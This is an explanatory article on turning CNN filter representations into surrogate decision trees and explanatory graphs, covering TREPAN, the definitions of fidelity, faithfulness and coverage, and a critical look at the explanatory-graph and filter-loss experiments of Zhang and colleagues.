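# Turning CNN representations into explanatory graphs and decision trees: methods, faithfulness and limits

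## CNN filters, surrogate models, and what faithful means

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer model that classifies images by running them through layers of small pattern detectors, called filters. The filters start as random numbers, and a training procedure, not a person, adjusts them until the network labels a large collection of example images well. The trained network often has hundreds of filters in each layer, with no description of what each one detects. Researchers have therefore built more readable substitutes for the network, such as graphs whose nodes stand for parts of an animal, decision trees, and lists of if-then rules.

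Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, describe a CNN that predicts whether the person in a photograph wears lipstick. Masking the mouth, or pasting in a different one, hardly changed the lipstick score, because the CNN had learned to infer lipstick from other features, such as the eyes, that tend to accompany it in the training photographs. High test accuracy does not rule this out, since the same features accompany lipstick in the test photographs. An explanation of this CNN should therefore mention the eyes. A neat decision tree with a branch for "red lips" would be worse than no tree, and it is harder to distinguish from a correct tree than it seems.

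### How a CNN computes

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. A filter is a small block of weights, say 3 by 3. The network places the block over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and stores the sum. It then shifts the block one step and repeats until it has covered the whole image. The result at position p is z(p) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where the w's are the weights and the x's are the numbers in the patch at p.

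A filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle, +1 down the right, and no bias detects one kind of vertical edge. On a blank wall the products cancel and the sum is zero. Where a dark area meets a bright one to its right, the sum is large and positive. Where bright meets dark, the sum is negative. The network then applies the ReLU step, max(0, z), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinear step between layers, a stack of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing. Networks in the 1990s mostly used a smooth S-shaped curve instead of ReLU. The grid of numbers left after this step is the filter's feature map for that image, which records where the filter responded and how strongly.

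Second-layer filters process the first layer's feature maps the same way first-layer filters process pixels, so they can respond to arrangements of edges. Later layers can respond to arrangements of those arrangements, and eventually to patterns that look to people like fur or a beak. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each 2-by-2 square.

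One entry in a deep feature map thus depends on a whole region of the original image, called its receptive field. Two layers of 3-by-3 filters give a theoretical receptive field of 5 by 5 pixels, each further layer widens it, and pooling makes it grow faster. Zhang and Zhu, citing earlier measurements, note that the region that mainly determines the entry is smaller. People usually interpret a filter by cutting out the image patches that activate it most strongly, so a patch cut to the theoretical size will include things that had almost no influence on the filter's response.

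One or more fully connected layers follow the last convolutional layer. Each unit in them takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer, wherever in the image they came from. The last of these layers produces a score for each class, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 4 for "cat" and 2 for "dog" give about 88% and 12%, as do scores of 14 and 12. Because the probability of "cat" can rise merely because the score for "dog" fell, explanations often target the class score before softmax, which concerns only one class.

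Each step in a CNN is simple arithmetic, but the network as a whole is very hard to interpret. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explained why this was true of the much smaller networks of his day, and the same reasons apply to CNNs. The networks have too many weights, the effect of one input depends on the values of others, and the units inside the network may not correspond to concepts people have words for. A meaningful feature may be spread over many units, and a single unit may contribute to many features. For example, the same CNN filter may respond to both the head and the tail of an animal.

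### Trees, graphs and surrogates

A decision tree classifies by a sequence of tests. Craven illustrates this with an invented tree for heart disease. The root tests the resting electrocardiogram and has a branch for each of three possible outcomes. A lower node tests whether cholesterol exceeds 200. Each path ends in a leaf labelled "disease" or "okay", and the tests along the path give the reason for that answer. Standard algorithms grow such trees from data by choosing, at each node, the test that most reduces uncertainty about the class, then repeating this on each branch.

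A graphical model is a different sort of network, in which nodes stand for quantities that may be uncertain, edges stand for direct dependencies between them, and numbers attached to the edges or nodes give the strength of those dependencies. If one node stands for "there is a head here" and another for "there is a neck here", an edge between them can encode that the two tend to occur together and roughly how far apart they are. The explanatory graph, the best-known graph built from CNN filters, is a graphical model.

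Either structure can serve as a surrogate model, a simpler model built to stand in for a network and explain it. The simple model is usually fitted to the network's outputs on a set of inputs, with the true labels discarded. Training one model on the outputs of another, instead of on the true labels alone, is called distillation. It is appealing partly because it requires few new methods. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that existing solvers for optimal trees and rule lists work on a surrogate once the labels are replaced with the network's outputs. The same survey distinguishes surrogates that must match the network only on a finite set of examples from those that must match it on every input in the domain. Most surrogates in use are of the first kind.

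### Opening the network or querying it

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks before deep learning. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) credits Andrews and colleagues in the 1990s with dividing the methods into three kinds. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and explain its outputs in terms of its inputs. Decompositional methods extract rules for individual parts of the network and combine them into an account of the whole. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches.

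A toy network from Craven shows how rules can be extracted from a network's weights. It has five yes-or-no inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. The output switches on when the weighted sum, including the bias, exceeds zero. If inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, the sum is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 whatever the other two inputs are, so "1 and 2 and not 5" is a valid rule. Without the condition on input 5, the sum can fall to −3 and the rule fails. This rule and two others of the same length describe the network exactly. Searching for such rules is difficult in larger networks because n inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules of this form, since each input can appear, appear negated, or be absent. Twenty inputs give almost 3.5 billion.

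TREPAN, the ancestor of today's tree surrogates, avoided that search by not looking inside the network. Craven and Shavlik presented the algorithm in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who surveyed combinations of trees and neural networks, count it as the first pedagogical method to use a decision tree. TREPAN treats the network as an oracle that returns a class for any input, and grows a tree from those classes.

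It begins by having the network label the training examples. Then it expands the tree one node at a time, always choosing the node with the largest potential gain. It measures this as reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and network agree. For example, a node that 10% of inputs reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.05, so it is expanded before a node that 40% reach, with 90% agreement, which scores 0.04. The tests take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", which lets a single node express fairly complex logic.

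An ordinary tree-learning algorithm has fewer and fewer examples to work with as it moves down the tree, so it chooses the lower tests badly. TREPAN, by contrast, can generate new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a node, drawing each feature at random from its distribution in the training data, and have the network label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test. TREPAN stops extending a branch once it is very likely that the network assigns nearly all inputs reaching that point to one class. Craven and Shavlik also capped each tree at 15 internal nodes to keep it readable.

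They tried it on four tasks, with networks that had at most one layer of 40 hidden units. They compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN fidelity to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
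| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees copied from networks were more accurate than trees learned from the data in all four tasks, though on promoters the difference was not statistically significant. That is a good result for trees of 15 nodes or fewer. The promoter task has two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. The share of cases where only the tree was right can therefore be calculated from the two accuracies and the rate of agreement, and it is roughly 6%. These cases raise the tree's accuracy but count against it as an explanation of the network, because it was supposed to reproduce the network's mistakes as well.

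TREPAN does not carry over directly to photographs. Its inputs were between 13 and 64 named quantities, such as cholesterol. The inputs of a CNN are pixels, and a tree that tests whether pixel 4,117 is brighter than 0.6 explains nothing. TREPAN's invented inputs would not be much use either, since an image whose pixels are each drawn independently from their own distributions looks like static. Li and colleagues note more generally that ordinary trees need tabular data or hand-made features. Many of the methods for CNNs therefore build their explanations from the network's filters, which requires looking inside the network. This raises the question of whether a filter has a meaning that a node could use.

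### Accuracy, fidelity, faithfulness, coverage

Most judgments of a surrogate rely on four terms that people often confuse. In the definitions below, h(x) is the network's answer on input x, g(x) is the surrogate's answer, and y is the true label.

- Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which g(x) = y. It compares the surrogate with the world.
- Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which g(x) = h(x). It compares the surrogate with the network. Where the outputs are scores instead of classes, fidelity measures how close the two scores are.
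- Faithfulness is the degree to which the surrogate gives the reasons the network really uses, over and above giving the same answers.
- Coverage is the share of something that the surrogate accounts for, and the something needs naming: filters, activations, inputs or decisions.

A surrogate's accuracy on the data can be higher or lower than its fidelity to the network's output. The promoter tree's accuracy was slightly higher. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports the reverse for regression tasks, where simple linear surrogates closely tracked a network's output but predicted the data worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

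Coverage is easy to overlook because fidelity can be high even when coverage is low. Suppose a rule list gives an answer on only 700 of 1,000 images and agrees with the network on 693 of them. Its fidelity is 99% on those 700 images, but the other 30% of the images have no explanation. Similarly, a tree that mentions 40 of a layer's 512 filters covers about 8% of them, whatever its fidelity.

Fidelity can mislead even at full coverage when one class dominates the test set. For example, a network that detects animals in wildlife photographs might be tested on 1,000 images, 900 of which show only background. If a surrogate agrees with the network on all 900 background images and on 50 of the 100 animal images, its overall fidelity is 95%, but its fidelity on the animal images is only 50%. If the network classifies every image correctly, a surrogate that always returns "background" would still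 reach 90% overall. Reporting fidelity separately for each class reveals the problem.

A table of agreement cannot show that a surrogate reaches the same outputs as the network by using different features. Suppose a network has learned to recognise cows from photographs in which cows always stand on grass and grass never appears without a cow. The network relies on the grass, but a surrogate fitted to its outputs happens to rely on the cow's shape. On a test set drawn from the same photographs, the two agree on every image, so fidelity is 100% overall and for each class, even though the explanation is false. Detecting the error requires changing the inputs. If the cow is on a beach, the network misses it and the surrogate does not. If the meadow is empty, the network still detects a cow. Masking the mouths in the lipstick case was a test of this kind on a real network.

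A surrogate that agreed with the network on every possible image, including beaches and empty meadows, would have to depend on grass just as the network does. Its intermediate steps might still not correspond to anything inside the network, since two programs can compute the same function by different routes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* nevertheless calls a surrogate "faithful" when its outputs are identical everywhere, which is a stricter form of fidelity in the terms above. Work on language models suggests that the distinction matters in practice. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines open models as stand-ins for closed ones and finds that neither matching predictions nor matching internal mechanisms imply matching attributions, meaning the same division of credit among the inputs.

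Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to measure, because there is rarely a known correct explanation to compare with. Looking at a few examples to see whether they make sense tests plausibility instead. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, treats fidelity, coverage and plausibility to humans as separate criteria, and warns that faithfulness and plausibility need not go together. The cow-shaped surrogate is very plausible because it matches what a person would have hoped the network was doing.

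### Does the structure belong to the network?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gathers results showing that many widely used methods return plausible-looking explanations for neural networks whose weights are random and which have learned nothing. In the paper's own small demonstration, a simple classifier reading the internal activations of an untrained language model could tell positive from negative film reviews with better than trivial accuracy. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the time. Because they did not correct for making many comparisons at once, the analysis identified regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

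This also applies to graphs and trees. TREPAN returns a tree of at most 15 internal nodes for any classifier it queries, including one with random weights. That tree might even have high fidelity, but it would then correctly describe a meaningless function, and it would be a mistake to read its branches as knowledge the network had learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same method on the same architecture with randomised weights to see how much of the finding remains. This is a stricter test than a comparison with pure chance.

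Testing with randomised weights does not address the other difficulty the paper raises, that several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. In the cow example, a tree about grass and a tree about shape fit the same test set perfectly, and the method's built-in preferences partly determine which one it produces. Similarly, a method that looks for object parts and draws one node for each will produce a graph of object parts. A readable graph or tree is therefore very weak evidence about the network behind it, and each method needs further evidence that the structure comes from the network rather than the method itself.

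## The explanatory graph: object parts mined from filters

An explanatory graph summarises the feature maps of a trained CNN. Each node stands for one object part that one filter responds to, and each edge records how two parts are usually positioned relative to each other. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to deal with filters that respond to several things at once. In a photograph of a horse, such a filter's feature map may have peaks at the head, the neck and a patch of background.

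A graph with one node per filter would therefore have nodes with no single meaning. Zhang and colleagues instead split each filter into several nodes, so that one node represents the head across images, another represents the neck, and none represents the background. They use the term "part pattern" for an activation peak that marks a common part of the object. The method needs no part labels and works on an ordinary CNN. A later method from the same group instead trains the network with a filter loss, an extra penalty that pushes each filter towards one part.

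Without labels, it is hard to tell a peak that marks a head from one that is noise. Zhang and colleagues assume that a peak marking a real part keeps a stable position relative to the peaks of other filters. If a peak marks a horse's ear, for example, some other filter should respond to the horse's face, and the ear should lie at about the same distance and in the same direction from the face in every picture. A peak on a tuft of grass will have no such stable position relative to another peak.

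### A peak with a constant offset

Suppose the graph already has a node for the horse's face, and a filter in the layer below has three peaks in each of three photographs. The numbers in this table are invented pixel coordinates, measured right and down from the top left corner. The table lists each peak's position, then its offset from the face.

| Photograph | Face node | First peak | Second peak | Third peak |
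|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (60, 50) | (70, 30), offset +10, −20 | (100, 85), offset +40, +35 | (20, 150), offset −40, +100 |
| B | (40, 80) | (52, 61), offset +12, −19 | (79, 116), offset +39, +36 | (150, 20), offset +110, −60 |
| C | (90, 65) | (99, 44), offset +9, −21 | (131, 99), offset +41, +34 | (10, 40), offset −80, −25 |

The first peak moves 47 pixels to the right between photographs B and C but stays about 10 pixels to the right of the face and 20 above it. The method keeps it as a node, and a person looking at the image patches would probably call it an ear. The second peak has a different but equally steady offset from the face, so it becomes a second node of the same filter, perhaps for the neck. The third peak has no steady offset, so the method treats it as noise.

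A node V in the graph belongs to one filter and has two learned properties: a usual position, μ_V, and a set of linked nodes in the layer above, E_V. The layer above comes later in the CNN, and its nodes usually represent larger parts. Only the displacement between linked nodes matters, so an object such as a horse can appear anywhere in the image.

An edge means that two patterns tend to appear together with a steady displacement. It is not one of the CNN's own connections. The algorithm doesn't use the weights between the two filters to draw it, and the two layers need not be neighbours in the CNN.

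### The formulas

The method treats a feature map as a cloud of points. Zhang and colleagues call the points "activation entities", and the number of them at an entry x of the map is

F(x) = β · max(f(x), 0),

where f(x) is the filter's normalised response at x and β is a constant, set to 1. An entry with response 3 counts as three points in the same place, so strong responses influence the result more than weak ones.

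Each filter then gets a mixture model, a standard statistical tool that explains a cloud of points as coming from several overlapping sources. The sources here are the filter's N nodes plus one dummy component for noise. If pₓ is the position of entry x on the input image, the probability of the whole map is

P(map) = ∏ₓ [ Σ_V P(V) · P(pₓ | V) ]^F(x).

The sum runs over the N nodes and the dummy, each with the same prior probability, P(V) = 1/(N + 1). Using positions on the image instead of in the feature map makes layers with different grid sizes comparable.

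The edges enter through P(pₓ | V), which measures how well node V accounts for a point at pₓ. For an ordinary node with M links it is

P(pₓ | V) = γ · ∏ 𝒩(pₓ | p_V′ + μ_V − μ_V′, σ²_V′)^(1/M),

where the product runs over the linked nodes V′, p_V′ is the place where V′ was found in this image, and 𝒩 is the bell-shaped Gaussian density. Each linked node gives its own prediction of where V should be, namely its current position plus the usual displacement. The exponent 1/M turns the product into a kind of average, so that a node does not become more exacting merely by having more links. For the dummy component the value is a constant, γτ, with τ set to 0.1. The factor γ is a normalising constant that drops out during learning.

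Zhang and colleagues show that this product reduces to a single Gaussian centred on μ_V + Δ. The shift Δ is a weighted average of how far the linked nodes in this image have moved from their usual positions, and nodes with steadier positions get more weight. If all the linked nodes lie 20 pixels left of their usual positions, the Gaussian is centred 20 pixels left of V's usual position.

To locate a node in an image, the method picks the entry of the filter's map with the highest score

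S(x) = F(x) · P(pₓ | V).

In photograph B the face is at (40, 80). The learned displacement is (+10, −20), so the ear should be at (50, 60). This example uses a single link and a Gaussian with a spread of σ = 10 pixels, scaled to equal 1 at its centre. The peak at (52, 61) has a compatibility of 0.975, and if the filter's response there is 3, the score is 2.9. If the response at the neck is 5, choosing the strongest response would put the ear there, but the neck is so far from the expected position that its score for the ear node is about 0.00000001.

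### Learning from the top down

To fit the graph to the training images, the algorithm searches for the positions μ_V and links E_V that maximise the product of P(map) over those images. It learns one layer at a time, starting with the last of the chosen convolutional layers. After learning a layer's nodes, it locates each of them in every training image and uses those locations to learn the layer below.

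Within a layer, the algorithm follows the pattern of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning points to sources and improving the sources. The assignment step gives each node a share of each point according to how well the node accounts for it. In the simplified example above, the ear node would get 0.975 / (0.975 + 0.1), or about 91%, of the nearby peak, and the dummy would get the rest. The third peak would go almost entirely to the dummy. The algorithm then moves each μ_V slightly towards the points assigned to its node.

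The algorithm then chooses the node's M links from the layer above, with M = 15. In the largest network tested, a node can have thousands of candidate links, so trying every combination is impractical. The algorithm instead chooses links greedily to maximize the probability of the feature maps. It repeats the whole cycle 20 times.

The top layer has no layer above it, so its nodes get a single artificial link to the point (0, 0). This reduces the formula to an ordinary Gaussian around a fixed place in the picture. The model therefore assumes that each large part appears in roughly the same place in every image. This is reasonable for the photographs Zhang and colleagues used, which were cropped tightly around one animal, but it would be a poor assumption for uncropped photographs. The assumption also affects how much their stability results can show.

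### The networks and the nodes

Zhang and colleagues built explanatory graphs for four networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and the encoder of a VAE-GAN. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The ResNets are much deeper, with 50 and 152 layers. The VAE-GAN learns to compress and generate images, not classify them.

The images covered 37 animal categories, of which 30 came from the ILSVRC 2013 detection dataset, six from Pascal VOC Part, and one, birds, from CUB200-2011. The six Pascal animals are also among the 30 from ILSVRC, so the categories cover 30 different kinds of animal. For each category, the researchers took a VGG-16 or ResNet pretrained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it to distinguish cropped pictures of that animal from background. They trained the VAE-GAN only on the cropped animal pictures.

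The explanatory graph for VGG-16 covered the ninth, tenth, twelfth and thirteenth convolutional layers. Each filter had 40 nodes in the first two of these layers and 20 in the other two. With 512 filters in each layer, the graph had 512 × (40 + 40 + 20 + 20) = 61,440 nodes. The ResNet graphs had three layers, with 40, 20 and 10 nodes per filter, or 15,360 in all.

Zhang and colleagues first ask how many types of pattern each filter has memorised. Their method cannot answer this, because the researchers choose the number of nodes per filter before learning starts. A filter that responds only to heads gets 40 nodes, just like a filter that responds to six different parts. The top ResNet layer is an extreme case, with 10 nodes for each 7 by 7 feature map, which has only 49 entries. With so many nodes per filter, some may divide one part into several neighbouring spots.

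The graph's size also limits how much of it a person can read. Zhang and Zhu describe the graph as a compression of tens of millions of feature-map entries into tens of thousands of nodes. The ratio is lower for the four VGG-16 layers, which have about one million entries per image at the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, or roughly 16 per node. When the researchers drew a four-layer graph, they showed only 1% of the nodes and 10% of those nodes' edges for clarity. They expect any one image to trigger only a small subset of the 61,440 nodes, which helps, but that still leaves many nodes to read.

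### Does a node stay on one part?

The researchers first looked at the nodes by cutting out 70 by 70 pixel patches around each node's highest-scoring detections. Many of the resulting rows of patches appear to show the same part on different animals. These rows are persuasive, but they include only the best detections.

A rating experiment tested this more systematically. For each node, the researchers kept the highest-scoring detections that together made up about 30% of the node's total score across all images. People then counted how many of these detections showed the same object part. If 18 of 20 showed a head, for example, the node's purity would be 90%. For comparison, the raters also judged the raw filters, once from all the activated areas of the map and once from the highest peak alone. Zhang and colleagues report that the nodes represented parts much more meaningfully than the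 filters did.

The comparison favours the nodes more than it first appears to. The ratings concerned the second layer of the graph, which in VGG-16 has 512 filters and 20,480 nodes. The researchers averaged filter purity over all 512 filters. To match that number of filters, they averaged node purity over only the 512 nodes with the highest total scores, which is 2.5% of the nodes in the layer. The result shows that the graph contains a good set of nodes as large as the set of filters, but it gives little evidence of how pure a randomly chosen node is.

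Location instability is a second measure, which requires no raters. It uses photographs in which annotators have marked the bird's head, back and tail. The researchers measured the distance from the node's detected position to each of the three landmarks, divided by the length of the image diagonal. They then took the standard deviation of each distance across images and averaged the three:

instability = (sd_head + sd_back + sd_tail) / 3.

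A node that always marks the beak will stay at nearly the same distance from the head landmark. For example, distances of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 have a standard deviation of about 0.016. A detector that switches between the beak and the wing will have a larger standard deviation. Even a perfect beak detector would not have a standard deviation of zero, because the distance from beak to tail changes when the bird turns or bends.

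| Network | Raw filters | Graph nodes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 | 36% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 | 36% |
| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 | 54% |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.1944 | 0.1066 | 45% |

In a 224 × 224 pixel image, the VGG-16 figures correspond to a spread of about 20 pixels for nodes and 44 for filters. Two older methods for finding mid-level patterns scored 0.1341 (using image patches) and 0.2291 (using CNN filters).

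The reduction is large and appears in all four networks, but I would interpret its size cautiously for two reasons, both of which come from how the method uses position.

The selection for nodes partly favours the property that the test measures. The researchers tested only the 500 best nodes, under 1% of the VGG-16 graph, and for each node only the 20 images with the highest scores. A node's score is its activation multiplied by its positional fit, so choosing the highest scores favours images in which the activation peak lies where the graph predicts. Selection for the raw filters used activation alone.

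The other is the cropping, since heads and tails tend to appear in similar places in tightly cropped pictures of birds. The nodes in the top layer have a fixed expected position in the crop, and the nodes below inherit their positions from them. A detector that always pointed to the same spot might therefore do fairly well. Its instability would depend only on how much the landmarks move from one crop to another. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for such a detector, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.1398 and 0.0638 comes from recognising parts and how much from their usual positions. A run on a network with random weights, the control that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, would have been useful for the same reason.

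### Finding a head from three examples

The third experiment tested whether the nodes are useful for another task. The researchers took three pictures of an animal, each with a box drawn around the head, and used the graph to find heads in new pictures. The nodes have no names, so the researchers added an And-Or graph. Its "head" node is an OR node, which chooses between three templates, one for each labelled example. Each template is an AND node, which combines many nodes from the explanatory graph.

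*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), the longer journal version of the work, gives the scoring rules. To build a template, the method ranks all the nodes by their score on the labelled picture, multiplied by a Gaussian that favours nodes close to the labelled head. It keeps the top K and records the displacement between each one and the head. In a new picture, the method finds the best position for each kept node and adds the node's displacement to get a vote for the head's location. For each template, it averages the votes and sums the scores, then selects the template with the highest total.

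K is surprisingly large. The researchers set it to 10% of all nodes for two of the datasets and 40% for Pascal VOC Part. In a VGG-16 graph, that is 6,144 or 24,576 nodes for one head, although Zhang and Zhu mention hundreds in their survey. The Gaussian is also wide, with a standard deviation of 30% of the image width, so nodes on the shoulder or chest can vote. The method can therefore locate a head accurately even if no single node represents one.

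The next table gives the average distance between the predicted and true head positions, relative to image size. Lower is better. CNN-PDD is an earlier method that selects filters to locate parts. The linear classifier uses features from one of VGG-16's fully connected layers, and Fast R-CNN is a standard object detector. "Supervised And-Or graph" is an earlier method from the same group, which uses the part labels to choose its patterns from the CNN.

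| Method | CUB200 | Pascal VOC Part | ILSVRC animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph with And-Or graph | 0.0862 | 0.1765 | 0.1250 |
| Supervised And-Or graph | 0.0915 | 0.1767 | 0.1344 |
| CNN-PDD | 0.2333 | 0.260 | 0.225 |
| Linear classifier on VGG-16 features | 0.3120 | 0.244 | 0.184 |
| Fast R-CNN, fine-tuned twice | 0.4131 | 0.303 | 0.246 |

The explanatory graph reduced the error by 63% on CUB200 and by about 30% on the other datasets, compared with the best other method excluding the supervised And-Or graph. In the slides *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, Zhang summarises this as a reduction of one third to two thirds. These averages include some poor results. For example, five of the nine other methods in the main comparison located the heads of Pascal's cows more accurately than the explanatory graph did.

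The supervised And-Or graph does almost as well as the explanatory graph on CUB200 and ILSVRC, and effectively as well on Pascal. Most of the advantage over Fast R-CNN and the others therefore does not depend on the explanatory graph. It seems to come from combining many small patterns from a CNN's convolutional layers, which both And-Or methods do. A large detector is also at an obvious disadvantage when it has to learn from three labelled heads. The explanatory graph finds its patterns without part labels and performs no worse for it, which is a real achievement, but a smaller one than the comparison with Fast R-CNN suggests.

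### What the journal version adds

The journal version keeps the conference paper's model, settings and instability figures. Its main additions are the scoring rules for the And-Or graph, four more baselines, and a stricter test of localisation. The stricter test counts a prediction as correct only if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box is at least half of the area they cover together.

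By this standard, Zhang and colleagues located on average 20.3% of heads on Pascal VOC Part and 39.1% on the ILSVRC animals, compared with 15.5% and 31.9% for Fast R-CNN, the best baseline on both. The results ranged from 3.5% for lobsters to 67.3% for giant pandas. The explanatory graph still misses most heads, partly because the And-Or graph estimates a part's centre but not its size, so a well-placed box can fail for being too large or too small.

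The new baselines are also relevant to the worry about cropping, because several of them received the position of each image patch as an extra input. This hardly changed their results, which is some evidence that position alone does not solve the task. The evidence is weak, however, because the position was only two numbers added to a very long list of visual features, and a classifier trained on three examples could easily fail to use them.

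### Useful features and the network's decision

Even perfect localisation results would show only that the CNN's feature maps contain enough information to find a horse's head, not that the CNN uses the head to recognise a horse. In the lipstick case, a graph might have located mouths very accurately even though the network's score hardly depended on them.

The explanatory graph doesn't depend on the network's decisions, because the algorithm uses only the feature maps up to the last convolutional layer. It never uses the class scores or the fully connected layers that produce them. If the final layer of the horse network were reversed, so that it labelled every horse "background" and every background "horse", the feature maps and the graph would stay the same. The algorithm also produced a graph with nodes for bird parts from the VAE-GAN encoder, which had no decision for the graph to explain.

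The explanatory graph does not predict the CNN's output, so fidelity, as the term is used for surrogates, does not apply to it. One could call the graph a surrogate for the feature maps, but not for the classifier.

The journal version compares the explanatory graph with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients of the class score to highlight the image regions that influence that score. Zhang and colleagues observe that Grad-CAM concentrates on the most discriminative parts of the animal, while the heat maps from their graph spread evenly over all of its parts. They present this as a strength, and it is useful for listing the parts that the filters respond to. But it is a weakness for explaining why the network classified an image as a horse, because the heat maps don't distinguish the parts that mattered from those that didn't.

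It is also unclear how much of the feature maps the graph accounts for. In slides, Zhang calls explaining most of the information in a network, "e.g. 70%--90%", the key problem, and says that accurately explaining 100% will never be possible. The unexplained fraction of each layer could be calculated quite easily by adding up the share of activation assigned to the dummy component, which collects what no node accounts for, but neither version of the work reports it. The conference paper concludes that the graph is "a rough representation of the CNN", and the journal version adds that separating textures from filters remains difficult. The graph may therefore leave out the main evidence a network uses if, for example, it recognises zebras by their stripes.

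One of the visualisation experiments came close to testing what the nodes contribute to the decision. The researchers took the feature maps for the second layer of the graph, kept the entries assigned to the top 10% of nodes, and set everything else to zero. A separate network then reconstructed images from the result. The reconstructions kept the animal and lost the background, which shows that the nodes are mostly located on the animal. Passing the same maps through the remaining layers of the CNN would have shown whether it could still classify the image as a horse from those entries alone. Deleting one node's entries at a time would have shown which parts the classification depended on.

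## A decision tree of part contributions

*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, a 2019 conference paper by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, addresses the network's decision, which the explanatory graph leaves out. The method estimates how much each filter contributes to the class score for a given image. It then adds up the estimates for filters that mark the same object part to get each part's share, for example 60% from the head and 30% from the torso. It also groups images for which the network weights its filters similarly and arranges the groups in a tree, with a few broad groups at the top and single images at the bottom.

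Assigning the head a share of a prediction makes sense only if some filters respond to heads and little else. The researchers therefore first rebuild the network and retrain it with a filter loss, which pushes each filter to respond to one part.

### Training filters to have one peak

The filter loss comes from Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*. It acts on the feature maps of the top convolutional layers and needs no part labels. The loss compares each feature map with a set of templates, which are grids of the same size as the map. An n by n map has n² positive templates, one for each position μ where a part could be. At position p, the template for μ has the value

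t(p) = τ · max(1 − β · d(p, μ)/n, −1),

where d counts the horizontal and vertical steps from p to μ, β is 4, and τ is a small positive constant. There is also one negative template, with −τ everywhere, which stands for an image that does not contain the part.

On an 8 by 8 map, a positive template equals τ at its centre, τ/2 one step away, zero two steps away, and −τ four or more steps away. The fit between a map and a template is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A map with a single activation of 10 has a fit of 10τ with the template centred on that activation. If the map has another activation of 10 five steps away, the fit falls to 10τ − 10τ = 0, and no other template fits better.

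The method turns these fits into probabilities, p(x|T) = exp(fit of x with T)/Z_T, where Z_T is a normalising sum over the training images. The loss for a filter is then

Loss = −MI(X; T) = −Σ_T p(T) Σₓ p(x|T) log[ p(x|T) / p(x) ],

where the sums run over the templates T and the feature maps x. MI stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here the loss is low if a feature map reveals where the part is, or that the part is absent.

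Zhang and colleagues show that this loss equals a constant plus two kinds of uncertainty. The first is whether the map fits any positive template or the negative one, and training reduces it by making the filter respond to a single category of object. The second is which positive template the map fits. A map with two equal peaks fits two templates equally well, which leaves at least one bit of uncertainty. Training can remove that uncertainty by removing one peak.

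In practice, each training step uses one template per feature map. If the image belongs to the category that activates the filter most, the step uses the template centred on the strongest activation, so activations near the peak grow and distant ones shrink. For any other image, it uses the negative template, which shrinks all the activations.

The loss has no term for what the part looks like. A filter could satisfy it by peaking on the head in one photograph and the tail in the next, as long as it peaked only once in each. The researchers rely on the filter's weights, which are the same for every image, to keep it responding to one kind of pattern. They also assume that a shape repeated across an object is a texture rather than a part, so the loss discourages a filter from responding to all of a zebra's stripes.

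### How much the filter loss contributes

The rebuilt network also applies a mask. It finds a map's strongest activation, multiplies the map by the template centred there, and sets negative results to zero. This deletes every activation at least a quarter of the map's width from the peak. A masked filter therefore has one region of activity per image, whether or not the filter loss has worked.

The masked filters match object parts better than ordinary filters. The researchers took the strongest 0.5% of each filter's activations, marked the corresponding image regions, and compared them with annotated parts. They counted a match when the overlap between a region and a part exceeded 20% of the total area they covered. For VGG-16 networks trained on single animals from Pascal VOC Part, the average filter matched its best-matching part in 77.0% of images, compared with 49.5% for ordinary networks.

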